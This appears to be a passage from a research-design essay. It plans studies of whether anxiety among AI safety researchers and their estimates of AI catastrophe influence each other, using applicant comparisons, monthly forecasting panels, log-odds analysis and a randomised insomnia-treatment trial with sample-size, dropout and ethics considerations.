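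The low acceptance rates help, because luck probably decides many cases. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that some programmes receive thousands of applications per round, so reviewers have little time for each, and that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately. Applicants who just missed a place should therefore be much like those who just got one. A programme could improve the comparison by drawing lots among applicants it can't rank. With 150 accepted and 450 rejected applicants, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations.

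Rejection is upsetting, so a month after the decisions the rejected applicants may well be more anxious than the accepted ones for reasons unrelated to AI. Analysts should therefore wait at least a year before comparing the groups' distress. By then some rejected applicants will have joined another programme. Analysts should still count them as rejected, because reclassifying them would undo the benefit of comparing similar people, but this will make the field's effect look smaller than it is.

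Comparing accepted with rejected applicants can't show whether anxious people are more likely to apply, so the team would also need to survey people of similar age and training who applied for something else, such as a doctorate in ordinary machine learning. If the AI safety applicants were no more anxious than those people, and programmes didn't favour anxious applicants, the selection explanation would look doubtful.

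The selection explanation also predicts that joining the field raises the estimates of anxious and calm people by about the same amount. If anxious entrants' estimates rose much more, selection could not fully explain the link between distress and high estimates, and the emotion-first explanation would gain support. If joining raised people's estimates but not their distress, that would count against the belief-first explanation without refuting it, because a new job with a clear purpose could reduce distress by about as much as the new belief increased it.

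Many applicants will have read about AI risk for months before they apply. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that, in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, those who had thought more about advanced AI were more likely to give at least a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. Researchers with five years' experience or less also saw more risk than senior ones, so the comparison group has to match the applicants' age. To measure people earlier, the team could also enrol students in introductory AI safety courses. This seems practical because the organisers of the Alignment Jam, a series of short research events, said in response to the analysis that they already surveyed participants' attitudes before and after an event.

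### What to ask every month

Applicants who agreed would join a monthly survey panel, along with people who already work in AI safety. Participants would give their own probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, by 2050 and by 2100. They would do the same for dangers that have little to do with AI, such as an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption that kills a tenth of humanity.

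Small changes in wording can make such a question measure the wrong thing. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute at first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that a prediction of how people will vote is not a probability, and the institute changed its wording. In AI safety the two could differ a lot, since AE Studio's respondents misjudged what their colleagues believed.

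The panel could measure distress with the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8, a standard set of eight questions about depression. Both cover the past two weeks. One GAD-7 item is about how often the person has felt afraid, as if something awful might happen, and someone who gives a 60% estimate may answer "nearly every day" because of that belief alone. Analysts should check whether their results hold without that item. Half the participants, chosen at random, should give their estimates before they answer the questions on distress, because thinking about a bad two weeks could raise a person's estimate.

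The survey would also ask people how many weeks of paid work they have left and how many hours they spent on AI news in the past week. If distress and estimates both tended to rise as contracts neared their end, but were unrelated to each other among people with the same amount of time left, insecure work would be a likely common cause.

If a person's estimate rises after unusually anxious months, that would count against the belief-first explanation as a full account, and if her distress rises after her estimate increases, that would count against the emotion-first one. If neither predicted the other, both explanations would lose support, but only as accounts of month-to-month change. If all her estimates rose after anxious months, including the one for asteroids, that would suggest that anxiety affects her judgement in general.

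### Percentage points and log-odds

Estimates in this panel would probably range from below 0.1% to above 90%, and a change of ten percentage points means very different things across that range. Analysts can deal with this by using log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

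An estimate of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. An estimate of 1% has odds of 1/99 and log-odds of about −4.6.

Suppose a bad month doubles the odds that two people give to catastrophe. The person who started at 50% now says 67%, and the one who started at 1% says just under 2%. The first has moved about 17 times as far as the second in percentage points, but both have moved by ln 2, or 0.69, in log-odds. The two changes count as equal in log-odds because evidence of a given strength multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever a person starts. A rise of ten percentage points multiplies the odds by 1.5 for someone at 50% but by about 12 for someone at 1%.

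The choice of scale can change what a study seems to have found. The Forecasting Research Institute published results from a 2023 project that brought concerned people and sceptics together. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group therefore moved 250 times as far as the sceptics in percentage points, but only about 1.6 times as far in log-odds (0.29 against 0.18).

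Answers of 0% and 100% have no log-odds, so the survey should let people answer in the form "1 in 5,000". A change from 0.01% to 0.1% is also about as large in log-odds as a change from 50% to 91%, although the first may only mean that someone typed a different small number. The team should decide how to treat such answers before collecting data, and then check whether an analysis in percentage points gives the same result. If it doesn't, the effect may exist only among people at one end of the scale.

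### Panels that already exist

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the closest thing to the monthly panel. It includes 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Surveys go out about once a month and should continue through 2028. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, and the institute that runs the panel pays about $167 for it, so another fifteen short questions would not add much. The panel doesn't appear to measure distress, but the institute takes ideas for questions from its academic advisers and panelists.

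In May and June 2026, LEAP already asked its panelists how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 15%.

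These questions would need some changes. The 15% estimate includes risk from AI, so it can't be used as a measure of an unrelated risk. The questions also leave out a catastrophe in which everyone survives but is permanently powerless. Finally, the panel would have to ask for an overall estimate of AI risk, because an anxious panelist might raise hers without changing either of her answers about AI. If slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, and she gives the median answers of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid, then a 20% chance of rapid progress makes her overall estimate 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6%. If a bad month leads her to raise that chance to 50%, her overall estimate rises to 6%.

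LEAP also asks new questions nearly every month, but a panel study has to repeat the same ones. It first repeated a question in spring 2026, when it asked again how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, nine months apart, and that 74% of participants changed their answers by no more than one level. If catastrophe estimates are that stable, they may change too little over a year of monthly surveys to show whether distress affects them.

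LEAP is also not a panel of AI safety researchers. About 28% of the experts who answered the first survey, or roughly 95 of 339, had ties to effective altruism, under a broad definition that includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. The others would be more useful as a comparison group, because they know a lot about AI and mostly chose work other than AI safety. If distress and estimates were correlated among them as well, selection into AI safety could not explain the correlation in that group.

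### Treating distress without discussing AI

For the treatment trial, researchers would invite panel members who want help and score 10 or more on either questionnaire, the usual threshold for moderate symptoms. Half of them, chosen at random, would start an online insomnia programme at once, and the other half would start it after twelve weeks. The programme would not need to mention AI, so it would avoid the ambiguity of cognitive therapy.

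If the programme lowered distress and estimates fell further in the treated group, neither the belief-first nor the selection explanation could be complete. If distress fell but estimates didn't, the emotion-first explanation would lose support, at least the version in which a person's present distress keeps their estimate high. If the programme failed to lower distress, the trial would provide no evidence for or against any of the explanations.

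The expected effect is small, because it has to pass through two steps. Suppose treatment lowers anxiety by 0.5 standard deviations more than waiting does, and each standard deviation of anxiety moves the estimate by 0.2 standard deviations. The treated group's estimates should then fall by only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. The usual formula for the size of a trial is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect²

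The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With an effect of 0.1, the trial needs about 1,570 people per group.

Most of the variation in people's final estimates will have been there before the trial, and analysts can remove much of it by adjusting for each person's first estimate. If the first and last estimates correlate 0.8, the number of participants needed is multiplied by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which reduces it to about 565 per group. The table shows how this number changes with the assumptions. The second row uses the benefit of the Wuhan mindfulness course at eight weeks, and the third uses the strong effect of anxiety in Leila's example.

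| Treatment lowers anxiety by | Each standard deviation of anxiety moves the estimate by | Expected effect | People per group | People per group, adjusting for the first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.056 | about 5,000 | about 1,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 142 | 51 |

The trial would need 1,130 people, in two groups of 565. The 2025 count of people working full-time in AI safety found 1,109, with 620 in technical research and 489 in governance, advocacy and other work. The trial would be 21 people short even if all of them were distressed, volunteered and stayed to the end.

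That count is rough, because its compiler used an AI model to help find organisations and then estimated each one's staff from its website. It covers only organisations the compiler recognised as working on AI safety, so it misses many academics. A member of one university centre said it had about 18 technical staff, where the list gave 10, while someone at another centre, listed at 25, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that nobody has published a reliable headcount for 2026. But even if the true number were three times as high, the trial could use only the people who are distressed and want treatment.

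If 29% of the 1,109 AI safety staff felt hopeless or depressed, as in Clearer Thinking's survey, about 320 would be candidates. If a third of them joined, each group would have 53 people, enough to detect an effect of about 0.33. For an effect that large, anxiety would have to affect estimates more than three times as strongly as assumed in the first row of the table. A trial confined to this group could therefore detect only a large effect, and a null result would not rule out a modest one.

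The monthly panel makes it easy to improve on this. If the trial used three monthly estimates from before treatment and three from after, the random variation in each person's answers would partly cancel out. If any two of a person's monthly estimates correlate 0.8, the trial would need only about 200 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1. Estimates from months that are further apart will probably correlate less, so the real number would be higher.

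The field's counted staff could not supply even 400 distressed volunteers, so the trial would also have to recruit from other groups, most obviously fellowship applicants, and perhaps effective altruists and machine learning researchers who worry about AI. The result would then describe people who care about AI risk in general, rather than AI safety staff in particular. Someone who defends a 40% estimate at work every week may be less likely to change it than someone who has never had to explain it. The team should therefore check whether the effect was smaller among AI safety staff, though it would have too few of them to be sure.

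### People who leave and people who guess

People may stop answering because they feel worse, and in a trial this can look like a treatment effect. Suppose the sleep programme has no effect on estimates. Each group has 100 people, of whom 30 are very distressed. Their estimates average 50% and the other 70 people's average 30%, so the overall average is 36%. Half of the very distressed people in the treated group find the programme too demanding and stop answering. Nobody leaves the waiting list, because everyone on it still hopes for treatment. The treated group's average falls to 33.5% without anyone changing their estimate.

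The best protection against bias from dropout is to keep asking people for their estimates after they give up the treatment, if necessary by paying them to answer a single question, and to analyse everyone in the group they started in. The trial could also assign people to groups only after they had completed several monthly surveys, when most of those who soon lose interest would already have left. LEAP's surveys showed this pattern. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, but by only 4% between the second and third.

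Participants who report both their mood and their p(doom) every month may also work out that the study is testing for a link between them. A researcher who resents the idea that fear explains her views might deliberately keep her estimate unchanged or play down her anxiety. Another might lower his estimate after treatment because he assumes he ought to be less gloomy. People in the trial know whether they are on the waiting list, so these reactions could create a difference between the groups.

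Placing the catastrophe question among a dozen other forecasts would make the connection less obvious. Participants shouldn't see their previous answers, and at the end they should be asked what they thought the study was about, so that analysts can check whether those who guessed correctly behaved differently. LEAP also ties some rewards to accuracy on questions whose answers become known. This can't work for extinction, but it may get people used to reporting what they believe instead of answering to make a point. A stricter trial would replace the waiting list with another online course, equally long and pleasant but unlikely to relieve distress, so that both groups would expect to benefit.

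### Withholding treatment and raising fear

A waiting list delays help for distressed people, which is easier to defend if the wait is short, everyone gets the programme afterwards and people can seek other treatment in the meantime. Anyone who is severely depressed or at risk of suicide should get care at once instead of entering the trial. The PHQ-8 omits the question on suicidal thoughts that is in the longer PHQ-9. A team that asks that question every month needs someone ready to respond the same day. Treating the waiting group after twelve weeks also ends the comparison, so the trial couldn't show whether the programme lowers estimates a year later.

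Treatment could also change what people believe about their own field. Some AI safety researchers would be glad to learn that part of their estimate came from fear. Others might worry that feeling better will make them complacent. Before participants consent, the team should tell them that it is studying forecasts as well as sleep. It can do this truthfully without saying which result it expects, and explain the full hypothesis afterwards.

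This design relies on changes in people's estimates that happen anyway, when they join the field or new results appear, because deliberately raising the estimates of people who are already anxious would be hard to justify. Those events always bring other changes too, so the design would test the emotion-first explanation better than the belief-first one. A separate experiment on calm volunteers, using the unemotional texts described earlier, could improve the test of the belief-first explanation.

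Participants' privacy is at greater risk here than in most health research because the field is small. Someone's age, country, speciality and catastrophe estimate could identify them even without a name, which would expose their depression score. Unlike AE Studio, the team should therefore not publish its anonymised answers, and should let outside researchers check the results only on a secure system.
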